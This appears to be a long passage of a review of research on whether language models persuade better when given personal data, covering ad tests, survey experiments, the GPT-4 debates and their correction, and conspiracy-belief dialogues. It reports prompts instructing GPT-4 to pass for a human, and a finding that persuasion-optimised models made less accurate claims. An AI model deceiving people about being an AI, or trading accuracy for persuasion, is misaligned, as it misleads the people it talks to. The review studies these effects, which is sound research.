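El Fraihi and colleagues used Meta's A/B tool, and they state that their results combine the effect of the text with the effect of delivery. A personalized variant ranked first in every group by Meta's cost estimates. This is weaker evidence for personalization than it seems, because three of the five variants were personalized and one of them would often have come first by chance.

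The researchers also asked 800 people, 200 from each group, which text they preferred. Men, women and young adults most often chose the generic one, which had no measurable advantage on Meta's platforms. Older adults themselves preferred the text with added themes but thought their peers would prefer the one with the changed tone, which was the only strategy that significantly reduced older adults' engagement. An advertiser would have learned little from the survey about how people would respond to the ads.

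Personalization had a clearer effect on who saw the advertisements. In a separate experiment, El Fraihi and colleagues let Meta choose the audience, with no age or gender limits. They ran 30 copies of each advertisement and recorded the typical share of viewers who belonged to the group that advertisement was written for.

| Text written for | Picture only | Changed tone | Added themes | Changed emphasis |
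|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 62.7% | 64.2% | 62.4% | 61.9% |
| Women | 37.3% | 45.6% | 41.1% | 41.3% |
| Aged 18–24 | 40.9% | 41.1% | 45.7% | 49.1% |
| Aged 55 or over | 14.1% | 8.1% | 7.9% | 14.7% |

Well-chosen wording shifted the advertisement's delivery towards women or young adults by about 8 percentage points, although the advertiser had not asked Meta to target anyone. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson had raised this problem. The wording of a personalized advertisement can change who sees it, so a difference in sales or clicks may have nothing to do with how readers reacted.

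Meta's system seldom showed the travel article to older people, and two of the three texts written for them made it appear to them even less often. For the same money, the picture alone reached roughly 530 people aged 55 or over, while each of those two texts reached about 390.

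## Personalized and generic messages written by language models

Survey experiments avoid the problem that Meta's delivery system creates, because researchers randomly assign messages to participants. Language models have made these experiments much easier to run. A program can insert a participant's questionnaire answers into a model's prompt and show the participant the resulting message moments later, so thousands of people can each read a message written only for them.

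### From a profile to a message

Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 two nearly identical prompts. In both, they instructed it to act as an expert in political persuasion, pass for a human, and write about 200 words in favour of a given position. In the personalized prompt, they also listed facts about the reader and instructed the model to choose arguments, tone and style to suit that person without mentioning the facts.

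Suppose the position is that a city should charge drivers to enter the centre at rush hour, and the reader is a retired conservative man of 66. The two prompts might produce texts like these invented ones:

- Generic: "A $5 charge would take one car in five off the road at rush hour. Buses and ambulances would get through, and the money would repair our streets."
- Personalized: "Hard-working taxpayers built these roads. It's only fair that people who crowd them at the busiest hour pay their own way. After ten o'clock, driving in stays free."

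The language model has no record of how this man reacts to either argument. It relies on the words and ideas that tend to accompany descriptions such as "retired" and "conservative" in its training data. Tappin and colleagues, by contrast, chose their political advertisements with a model trained on thousands of people's measured reactions. The last sentence of the personalized text is useful to a man who can choose when to drive. The rest replaces three concrete benefits with an appeal to fairness, which helps only if he cares more about fairness than about traffic.

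Models also vary in how much they use a profile. El Fraihi and colleagues first asked three models for advertisements aimed at men, women, younger adults or older adults. Some of the texts addressed the group directly, while others showed no clear personalization. Refining the prompts made little difference, so the researchers wrote separate instructions for each of the three strategies they later tested on Meta's platforms.

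### Early successes, measured by ratings

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported some of the first positive results. Matz had also led the Facebook campaigns for the beauty retailer and the crossword app. In seven small studies with a total of 1,788 participants, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 wrote messages about phones, sneakers, holidays, exercise and climate policy. The prompts were very short, such as a request for an iPhone advertisement "for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". Other messages appealed to moral values such as loyalty and fairness.

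In most of these studies, people judged messages written for different kinds of people. In the first, 120 participants saw pairs of iPhone advertisements, such as one for extraverts and one for introverts, and chose which was more effective. The more extraverted people were, the more they favoured the extravert version. The same was true of openness and conscientiousness, but not of agreeableness. In a repeat with 471 people, telling some of them that an AI had tailored the advertisements to personality made no detectable difference. Of the 33 effects that Matz and colleagues tested across all seven studies, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were significant.

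Only the last study included a generic message. GPT-3.5 wrote advertisements for a weekend in Rome and for Nike sneakers, tailored to each of 297 people whose personality the researchers already knew. The researchers used only each person's most extreme trait, rather than several as planned, because ChatGPT wrote a separate sentence for each trait when given more than one. People who first saw a personalized advertisement for Rome were willing to pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic one, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly $5 to $228. When the researchers compared each person's answers to both advertisements, the difference was $58. For sneakers, the differences were $5 and $2, and neither was significant.

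The Rome result is evidence that a personalized message can improve on a generic one, although nobody had to buy the trip. Part of the gain may come from extra detail rather than personalization. In the examples that Matz and colleagues print, the generic advertisement has about 70 words and the personalized ones have between 95 and 120.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, studied political advertisements that had appeared on Facebook in Britain. They gave GPT-3 and ChatGPT a definition of openness and asked for two new versions of each advertisement, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. About 800 people then rated ten of GPT-3's advertisements from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness, and another 800 rated ten of ChatGPT's. Each standard deviation of mismatch between reader and text lowered the rating by about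 0.01 points for GPT-3, an effect that narrowly missed significance, and by 0.03 for ChatGPT. In two similar studies with the original advertisements, the drop was 0.07 to 0.08. The studies of AI-written advertisements had no generic version, so they did not test whether personalized advertisements were more persuasive than generic ones.

### Perceived and actual persuasion

Both papers mainly measured perceived persuasiveness, which is a reader's opinion of a message. Actual persuasion is a change in what people believe or do. A committed supporter of climate action may find a speech compelling but already be fully convinced. Someone comparing two phone advertisements may clearly prefer one even if neither would persuade them to buy the phone.

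Simchon and colleagues defend their use of ratings by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived persuasiveness and attitudes or intentions. Ratings are therefore informative, but the two measures share only 17% of their variation, so a message can easily gain on one and not on the other. In one experiment by Matz and colleagues, 320 people each saw one phone advertisement and one climate speech. Matching raised the ratings of both, but had no significant effect on what people would pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

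Ratings also make it hard to estimate practical effects. Simchon and colleagues calculate that tailoring would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000, and note that small shifts can decide elections. But they count people as persuaded when their rating of the advertisement passes the midpoint of a five-point scale. They did not measure whether these people changed their minds about a party or a policy.

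### Experiments that measured political attitudes

Hackenburg and Margetts ran the largest of these experiments, with 8,587 Americans, in July 2023. Participants answered questions about ten characteristics, including their age, education, occupation, religion, party and ideology. The researchers then assigned each person to one of four issues. For 64% of participants, GPT-4 wrote a message using correct facts about them. Another 10% got a message based on false facts, 16% got a generic message, and 10% got none. Everyone then answered five questions about their assigned issue. The table shows how many percentage points each type of message added to support, compared with no message.

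| Issue | Generic | Correct profile | False profile | Correct minus generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 | +1.65 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 | −4.65 |
| NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 | −2.75 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 | −0.66 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 | −1.37 |

Personalized messages did better than generic ones only on digital privacy, and the difference was not significant. Messages based on false profiles did just as well on that issue, so a good fit with the reader cannot explain the result. On China and NATO, personalized messages did significantly worse than generic ones.

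More data about each person did not clearly make the messages more persuasive. The researchers gave GPT-4 one, three, five, seven or nine correct facts, and each additional fact raised the effect by an average of 0.13 points. Going from one fact to nine would add about 1 point, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 2.6. The kind of fact, whether age, religion or party, made no significant difference either. Personalized messages persuaded people aged 46 or over more than younger people, but this was one of several subgroup comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance.

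Hackenburg and Margetts tested one model with one style of prompt. They later agreed, in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), that their result does not rule out the possibility that AI could make personalization work.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found a similar result with a more sensitive design. They asked people the same policy questions before and after the message, which removes much of the noise from stable differences between people. They ran two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on political topics in schools with 1,819. GPT-4 wrote arguments against the view each participant already held. For the personalized messages, they gave it the person's age, gender, race, religion, marital status, income, occupation, education, location, party and ideology.

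Personalized and generic messages had similar effects, generally moving attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they could have missed a smaller gain from personalization. A six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 had the same facts and argued its case directly was about as persuasive as a single message. Another kind of conversation, which encouraged people to find their own reasons for changing their minds, often had the weakest effect.

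Argyle and colleagues also compared the texts themselves by converting each message into a list of 1,024 numbers representing its meaning, so that similar messages have similar numbers. The personalized and generic messages formed separate clusters, but the clusters overlapped strongly when the researchers reduced each message to a one-sentence summary of its main argument. GPT-4 had changed the presentation far more than the argument. The experiments therefore test whether a tailored presentation helps, but provide little evidence about the effect of giving different people different arguments.

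In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Targeted Political Messaging*, Behl and Zarbock (2025) used a richer political profile. They asked 271 German speakers about four trade-offs, such as lower taxes against a stronger social safety net. GPT-4o turned each person's answers into a description of their politics, then used it to argue against their views on nuclear power, banning extremist parties, government debt and motorway speed limits. Average agreement with the message's position, on a scale from 1 to 9, was 3.22 after generic messages, 3.05 after personalized ones and 2.95 after messages based on the opposite profile. Personalized messages did slightly better than generic ones on party bans and debt, and worse on the other two topics, but none of these differences was significant.

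This small experiment provides more evidence that ratings can miss differences in persuasion. Participants rated the arguments almost identically for quality (4.69, 4.68 and 4.66), but agreed significantly less after reading messages based on the opposite profile than after reading generic ones.

### Charity appeals with money at stake

Caffier and colleagues measured behaviour as well as opinions. Participants saw posts from six American cancer charities on one page and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and humans wrote the other three. Each set had one generic post, one tailored to the reader, and one tailored to the opposite kind of person.

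In both studies, people gave less in response to posts based on a false profile than to posts based on a correct one. Correctly personalized posts had no significant advantage over generic ones in the first study, with 658 participants, but did better in the second, with 642. In the second study, each correctly personalized post received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for each generic post and 11.0% for each falsely personalized one.

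The second study reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first but had new human writers, so better tailoring by the AI cannot explain why it found a gain. In the first study, students and graduates trained in behavioural science wrote the human posts. In the second, members of the public wrote personalized posts for people of their own age, gender, politics and religiosity, and competed for a $10 prize. Caffier and colleagues think the writers' similarity to their readers helped. However, the gain did not differ significantly between human and AI posts, so the data cannot show which posts were responsible for it.

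The six posts also competed for the same ten cents, so a personalized post could do well by attracting money that would otherwise have gone to another charity on the page. That would help a fundraiser with rivals, but it wouldn't make people more generous. Participants also rated the posts from 1 to 7. In the second study, GPT-4.5's personalized posts scored 4.93 and its generic ones 4.94.

### Why false profiles do harm

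GPT-4.5's falsely personalized posts scored only 4.55. If a model ignored the profiles, its messages would be equally persuasive on average whether the profiles were correct or false. The lower ratings therefore show that GPT-4.5 used the profiles and that readers reacted to the difference. Human writers' posts showed no such drop, which suggests that the model followed the profiles more closely or more obviously than they did.

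GPT-4 also used the profiles it was given. Hackenburg and Margetts asked participants what kind of person would find the message they received most convincing. Participants whose message was based on a correct profile were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose someone "somewhat similar" to themselves than those who got a generic message. GPT-4 ignoring the data therefore does not fully explain why the experiment found no gain.

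Using a profile can still make a message worse. A simple model separates two effects. Suppose that writing for any particular profile has a fixed cost, for example because general arguments give way to specialized ones, and that a correct profile helps as much as a false one harms. Then

Cost of tailoring = generic − (correct + false) ÷ 2

Value of fit = (correct − false) ÷ 2

Gain = value of fit − cost of tailoring

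| Experiment | Cost of tailoring | Value of fit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts, points of support | 2.23 | 0.86 | −1.37 |
| Behl and Zarbock, agreement from 1 to 9 | 0.22 | 0.05 | −0.17 |
| Caffier and colleagues, ratings of AI posts from 1 to 7, second study | 0.20 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

On these figures, correct data helped in all three experiments, but not enough to make up for the loss from tailoring itself. The estimates are noisy, and the assumption that a correct profile helps as much as a false one harms may be wrong. If a false profile does more harm than a correct one does good, as Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found with liberal and conservative appeals, the loss from tailoring and the benefit of a correct profile are both smaller than the table shows.

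Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, found a likely source of this drawback. They asked GPT-4 to write smartwatch ads for people with different personalities. The ad for people low in openness offered "one-tap access to health data, calls, and payments", while the one for people high in openness called the watch "a timepiece of art" and included much less about what it could do. Participants in China generally preferred the practical version whatever their own personality. In this first study, matching messages to personality had a significant effect in only one of four combinations of trait and topic, conscientiousness and flu vaccination.

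When Xu and colleagues listed the product's main features in the prompt and varied only the style, matching messages to personality affected ratings more reliably. Some styles still suited a topic better for nearly everyone. People generally preferred an extraverted style for music festivals and an agreeable one for donations. This fits the context-matching experiments, which found that messages can work better when they suit the product. The study again compared messages written for opposite personalities, so it does not show whether fixing the content is enough for matched messages to beat a good generic one.

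Hofer, Haag and Islambouli (2026), in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, compared personality-based messages with messages written without personality data. Ninety people rated texts from four types of AI system, and using readers' Big Five scores did not improve the ratings of individual messages. But people who received a larger share of personality-based messages rated the messages as more personalized and appropriate overall. This may mean that small adjustments become noticeable only after many messages, but the ratings measure people's impressions of the messages, not persuasion.

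### The results side by side

The gains below are for personalized messages over the comparison in the fourth column. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain.

| Study | Model | Profile data | Comparison | Outcome | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, earlier studies | GPT-3, GPT-3.5 | Personality, values or ideology | Mismatched | Mostly ratings | Usually positive |
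| Simchon and colleagues | ChatGPT | Openness | Mismatched | Rating, 1 to 5 | 0.03 per standard deviation of fit* |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4 | One personality trait | Mismatched | Ratings | Reliable only with fixed content |
| Hofer and colleagues | Four AI set-ups | Big Five | Generic | Ratings | None for single messages |
| Matz and colleagues, Rome | GPT-3.5 | Most extreme trait | Generic | Stated willingness to pay | $117* |
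| Matz and colleagues, sneakers | GPT-3.5 | Most extreme trait | Generic | Stated willingness to pay | $5 |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | GPT-4 | One to nine personal facts | Generic | Political support | −1.4 points |
| Argyle and colleagues | GPT-4 | Demographics and politics | Generic | Change in attitude | None detected |
| Behl and Zarbock | GPT-4o | Four political trade-offs | Generic | Agreement, 1 to 9 | −0.17 |
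| Caffier and colleagues, first study | GPT-4.5 and humans | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Generic | Share of bonus donated | Not significant |
| Caffier and colleagues, second study | GPT-4.5 and humans | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Generic | Share of bonus donated | 2.6 points* |
| El Fraihi and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, LLaMA 3.1 | Age or gender | Generic | Engagement on Meta | Not significant |

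Personalization looks most effective in the top three rows, but researchers there compared matched with mismatched messages and mostly asked participants for ratings, and both choices favour personalization. None of the three experiments that compared personalized with generic messages on political attitudes found a gain, and two of the three estimates were negative.

The studies in the table also differ in the data the models were given. The studies of ratings mostly used personality, while the experiments on political attitudes used demographics and political views. No study in the table tested whether a message fitted to personality changes political attitudes more than a generic one does, so personality could still be the more useful kind of data. Hofer and colleagues found no sign of this for individual messages, but they measured only ratings.

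How much personalization helps probably also depends on the topic. Someone advertising Rome can emphasize nightlife to one reader and museums to another. But someone writing in favor of sanctions on China has to defend the same policy to every reader, and the strongest argument for it may be the same for most of them. This fits the result from Bayesian persuasion that knowing the listener helps most when people want different things.

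The models named in the table date from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models would raise the gain from personalization only if they improved personalized messages more than generic ones.

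## Debates and dialogues in which the AI is given personal data

The experiments so far mostly tested single messages, which allow only one chance to pick the right argument. In a conversation, an AI can use the information it has about someone in every reply. Two research teams gave an AI personal data about the other participant before a conversation and compared it with the same AI without the data. One of the studies is known for a figure that doesn't measure how much personalization added.

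### Ten-minute debates with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 Americans online and asked each for their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. A website then paired each person with another participant or GPT-4 as an opponent. It gave each pair one of 30 topics to debate, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and assigned the sides at random.

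Participants first rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5. They had four minutes to make their case, three to answer their opponent and three to conclude, then rated their agreement again. In half the debates, one debater could see the six facts about the other. When GPT-4 had the facts, it was instructed to use them "astutely" to write arguments that would persuade that particular person. With or without them, GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage.

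Because sides were assigned at random, someone who likes school uniforms might have had to argue against them. GPT-4 would argue for uniforms, and the researchers would count any movement towards uniforms as persuasion. But people who argue for a position tend to become more convinced of it. An earlier report on the first 820 participants, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), found that people who debated another person moved away from their opponent's side by an average of 0.22 points. Only those who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal data moved towards their opponent on average, by 0.14 points. Everyone in the experiment debated, so the researchers cannot separate the opponent's influence from the effect of arguing a case.

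### What the 81.2% compares

The baseline in the published results is debates between two people, neither of whom had personal data. The table shows how much each of the other kinds of opponent changed the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent's side.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
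| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The bottom row made the experiment famous, but it reflects both the switch from a human opponent to GPT-4 and the addition of personal data. Comparing the two GPT-4 rows isolates the effect of personalization. GPT-4's odds were 1.812 times the baseline with the data and 1.219 times without it, so the data raised its odds by about 49% (1.812 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 1.49).

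The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant (*P* = 0.04) and concluded that GPT-4 with personal data strongly outperformed GPT-4 without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that conclusion in an *Author Correction* published in September because of a calculation error. The correct figures are a gain of 48.7%, an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, and a *P* value of 0.07. Although the result against human debaters still holds, the corrected article states that the comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal data cannot on its own conclusively establish any benefit from personalization.

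A change from 0.04 to 0.07 makes little difference to the strength of the evidence, and the width of the interval matters more. Salvi and colleagues convert the 81.2% into the share of unequal comparisons that GPT-4 won. When GPT-4 with personal data and a human debater were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time (1.812 ÷ 2.812). The same calculation for GPT-4 with and without personal data gives 60%, with an interval from 49% to 69%, where 50% would mean that the data made no difference. The experiment makes it unlikely that personal data made GPT-4 much less persuasive, but it doesn't rule out that the data had no effect or more than doubled the odds.

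If the data did help, it is unclear how. Salvi and colleagues found almost no difference in writing style between GPT-4's texts with and without personal data, and suspect that the data changed which issues GPT-4 raised. Argyle and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their single messages, where GPT-4 changed the presentation more than the argument. Human debaters didn't clearly benefit from the data, but they had to read and use it under a time limit.

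The 81.2% figure is still cited as the effect of personalization. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) cite it as evidence that personalization is "a decisive factor", although they mention that the comparison was with humans who lacked the data. They also used it to set the sample size for an experiment on different ways of training a persuasive model. Every AI-written text in that experiment was personalized, so it could not measure the effect of personalization either. On ten topics chosen because opinions had shifted most in the debates, GPT-4's personalized texts changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did (*d* = −0.01).

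### More than 91,000 conversations

A much larger project measured the gain from personalization directly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, reports three studies of British adults by Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. The studies had 76,977 participants in total, but many people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 different individuals.

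Participants rated a policy on three scales from 0 to 100 and explained their view. They then chatted with a model that tried to persuade them to support the policy, and rated the policy again. Conversations could last two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group chatted about something unrelated, such as cats or dogs. For each persuasive conversation, the researchers randomly chose the model, one of eight persuasion strategies, and whether the model had personal data.

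Suppose someone rates a plan for high-speed rail at 30 and writes that it would waste money. A personalized chatbot knows this before its first message, and a generic one has to find it out or do without. The researchers supplied such data in three ways:

- **In the prompt.** In the first study, the model's instructions included the person's initial rating and written reasons. In the later studies, they also covered age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the initial view and the issue's importance to the person.
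- **In fine-tuning.** The researchers trained open models further on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study, roughly half of which included personal data.
- **In a reward model.** A second AI predicted which of several draft replies would persuade the person most, and personal data could inform its prediction.

Across all methods and studies, personal data added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points without it, an increase of about 5%. The gain is small but clearly different from zero, unlike the results of most earlier experiments with a generic comparison.

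The paper's supplement gives 11 estimates for different studies, types of model and training methods, ranging from −0.20 to 0.94 points. The approximate gains below are averages for each method, with more weight on the more precise estimates.

| How the AI used personal data | Gain in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with rating and reasons | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| Prompt with rating, reasons and nine other details | 0.4 | 0.0 to 0.9 |
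| Fine-tuning | 0.0 | −0.8 to 0.9 |
| Reward model, with or without fine-tuning | 0.7 | 0.2 to 1.1 |

Nine more details about each person made no visible difference. The two rows come from different studies, but the result fits earlier experiments by Tappin and colleagues and by Hackenburg and Margetts, in which extra personal details also added little or nothing. The methods do not differ significantly from one another.

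In the third study, people were slightly more likely to drop out of personalized conversations (3.6% against 3.0%). This could have inflated the gain if those who left were the least persuadable, but when the researchers counted everyone who dropped out as unmoved, the average gain fell only from 0.43 to 0.41 points.

### Training an AI to predict what will persuade

In most of the single-message experiments, the AI guessed from a profile what would persuade someone. Personalization might work much better if the AI learned from real attempts at persuasion, and the reward model is a test of this.

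The researchers took 56,283 conversations from the first study and cut each one off after the first turn, the second turn and so on. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict from each partial conversation how persuasive the whole conversation would be. It also learned to predict other things, such as the person's next message and whether they would mark the latest reply as compelling, which helped keep it from memorizing the training examples. About half the conversations came with personal data, including the person's own reasons for their view.

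In the later studies, the chatbot wrote at least 12 draft replies at every turn, and 20 in the third study. The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. This is close to the case covered by the formula for equally good messages, except that the system made a new choice at every turn.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that the method raised the persuasive effect of the open Llama models by 2.32 points (1.89 to 2.75). The smallest of them rose from about 6 points to 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models from OpenAI and xAI gained an average of 0.63 points (0.21 to 1.05).

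Giving the system personal data added less. The gain was about 0.9 points for Llama models with a reward model and about 0.2 for those without one. This suggests that a trained predictor makes better use of personal data, but the difference narrowly misses statistical significance, and the commercial models show no such pattern. The reward model therefore seems to have learned mostly which replies persuade people in general.

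This is stronger evidence that the gain is small than a failed prompt would be. The reward model was trained on measured changes in attitude, whereas the model that assembled individual climate messages for Sorace and colleagues was trained on which messages people preferred. The reward model also had tens of thousands of examples and each person's own reasons, which are more relevant to the issue than age or personality.

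However, the reward model could choose only between drafts that the same chatbot had written with the same strategy. If all 12 drafts defend high-speed rail with much the same argument, even perfect knowledge of the reader would help little in choosing between them. The researchers think this may be why the method did less for the commercial models, whose drafts may have been more alike. They also expect that a reward model choosing between strategies would do better. Their result limits how much personal data can help in choosing between similar replies, but it is much weaker evidence about choosing between very different ones.

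### Personalization compared with other changes

The same studies show what a persuader could gain in other ways.

| Change | Gain in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 | 2.55 to 4.65 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | 2.91 to 4.09 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.94 | 1.45 to 4.43 |
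| Reward model, Llama models | 2.32 | 1.89 to 2.75 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 0.21 to 1.05 |
| Personal data | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so the researchers attribute the difference to post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text. OpenAI has not published what it changed. The update increased persuasiveness by about eight times as much as personal data did. The figure for computing power is an average across all models. Among the commercial models alone, those trained with more computing power were not reliably more persuasive.

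Adding a participant's answers to a prompt takes almost no effort, whereas training a model with ten times the computing power can be very expensive. But asking the model for more facts is just as easy as personalizing the prompt, and it worked about five times as well. The basic prompt told the model to be as persuasive as it could.

The number of checkable claims seems to explain much of the difference between strategies. Each additional claim was associated with an increase of 0.30 points, so personal data added about as much as one or two more claims. The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The strategy that relied on facts also made the most persuasive models less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o used that strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used the others.

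Two of the strategies involved a kind of tailoring, and both were less persuasive than the basic prompt. Moral reframing, which appeals to people's own values, lowered the effect by 0.78 points. Deep canvassing, in which the chatbot first draws out the person's views and listens, lowered it by 1.53 points. Chatbots using these strategies made far fewer factual claims, so the lack of facts, rather than the tailoring, may explain the smaller effects.

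The advantage of conversation had nearly disappeared a month later. In the first part of the first study, participants who talked with GPT-4o were initially 8.8 points more supportive than the control group, compared with 6.1 points for those who read a single message. After a month, the differences were 3.2 and 3.0 points.

The researchers also used machine learning to find the most persuasive combinations of model, strategy, training and personalization. Conversations using these combinations moved people by an average of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for all conversations. Personal data added little elsewhere, so most of that increase must have come from the model, strategy and training.

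### How both results can be right

Several 2026 papers present the research as contradictory. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) calls the findings on personalization conflicting. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) contrasts the large British project, where it calls personalization "ineffective", with the debates in which personalized GPT-4 persuaded people better than humans did. "Ineffective" is not quite right, because the British project found a small but real gain. The GPT-4 result compares the AI with humans, so it isn't a gain from personalization. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) correctly describes the debates as a comparison with human debaters, and says the evidence that personalization makes AI more persuasive is mixed.

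*Personalized to Persuade* also describes a series of chatbot experiments that shows why a comparison with non-personalized answers matters. In the first three, all participants received answers personalized to their political preferences, and a later analysis identified personalization as the most effective strategy. The fourth added a group that received non-personalized answers, and the apparent advantage of personalization did not hold up.

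The results of the debates and the British conversations conflict much less when put on the same scale. Salvi and colleagues also analysed their data with a simpler model, in which the 81.2% increase in odds corresponds to 0.36 points on the 1-to-5 scale. At the same rate, the corrected gain of 48.7% is about 0.24 points, or 6 points on a 0-to-100 scale.

| | Debates | British conversations |
|---|---|---|
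| Number compared | 300 debates | More than 91,000 conversations |
| Personal data | Six demographic facts | Rating, reasons and up to nine other details |
| Gain on a scale from 0 to 100 | About 6 points | 0.43 points |
| 95% confidence interval | About −0.4 to 12.5 | 0.22 to 0.64 |

The conversion is rough, but the interval for the debates easily contains the interval for the conversations. There were far too few debates to detect a gain of 0.43 points. With ratings this variable, an experiment would need more than 100,000 debates for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true gain in the debates was also 0.43 points, an estimate of 6 or more would come up by chance about one time in 20. That is unlikely enough to take other explanations seriously, but far from enough to rule out chance.

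The true gain from personalization may well have been larger in the debates, because the tasks were so different. GPT-4 had only one or two sentences at each stage, so its choice of argument mattered a lot. Presenting many arguments or facts can partly substitute for tailoring. The British chatbots could present many arguments in one conversation, and the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims when told to rely on facts.

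Personalization also had more room to help in the debates, because GPT-4 without personal data did not move people towards its side on average, whereas the generic chatbots in Britain moved them by 8.5 points. The topics may have contributed too, since people had weaker opinions on many of them, such as school uniforms or keeping the penny in circulation. For the ten topics with the strongest opinions, even the advantage of personalized GPT-4 over humans was not significant.

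Finally, someone arguing for an assigned side may write nothing about what they really think, so the six facts were among the few clues GPT-4 could have about the debaters. In the British conversations, people gave their own views, and even a chatbot without personal data could ask why they opposed a policy and respond to the answer. The 0.43 points are therefore the gain from giving advance information to a chatbot that can already adapt to what people tell it.

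## Adapting to what a person reveals during a conversation

Suppose the city with the bus passes runs a chatbot that knows nothing about the people it talks to. A nurse writes that she can't use a pass because her shift ends at one in the morning, and the chatbot replies that a night bus leaves the hospital at 1:20. A leaflet for the whole city would have no room for that detail, and the city wouldn't have known to mention it from the nurse's age or personality. Most researchers would call this conversation non-personalized because the chatbot had no data about her when it began, even though its reply addresses her specific objection.

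The effect of such replies on persuasion is hard to isolate, because a conversation also gives people more to read than a single message does. In the large British project, talking with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message. The AI's answers to people's objections could explain that advantage, but so could the greater number of arguments.

### Conversations about conspiracy theories

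The best-known study of adaptive conversation is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In it, Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained what had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against their explanation, while a control group talked with the AI about something unrelated. The conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

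The researchers suspected that earlier attempts to correct such beliefs had failed because the evidence was not compelling enough or did not address the believer's own reasons. Someone who doubts the moon landings because of the shadows in a photograph learns little from a general history of the space programme. But the 20% is the effect of the whole conversation compared with one on an unrelated topic, so it doesn't show how much tailoring the evidence contributed.

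In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan has since alerted readers of the journal *Science* that the published analysis did not apply the screening rules as the article described them, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. These data cover 2,094 people who passed the screening, and the reduction is still about 20%. *Science* was evaluating the corrected results when it issued the alert.

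New experiments with 2,193 people also support the finding. The same three researchers, Costello, Pennycook and Rand, published them in November 2026 in *Just the Facts*. They removed parts of the treatment one at a time, using GPT-4 in the first experiment and GPT-5.2 in the second. The table shows how far belief fell on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column adjusts for people's initial belief, so it doesn't exactly match the differences between the averages.

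| Version | Fall in belief | Difference from standard conversation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 | |
| AI informs without trying to persuade | 11.6 | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| Researchers present the exchange as a debate | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
| Researchers reveal the AI's persuasive aim | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
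| AI persuades without facts or reasoning | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |
| **Second experiment** | | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 | |
| Single tailored message | 11.8 | −2.8 (−5.7 to 0.1) |
| Conversation on an unrelated topic | 1.4 | −13.1 (−16.5 to −9.7) |

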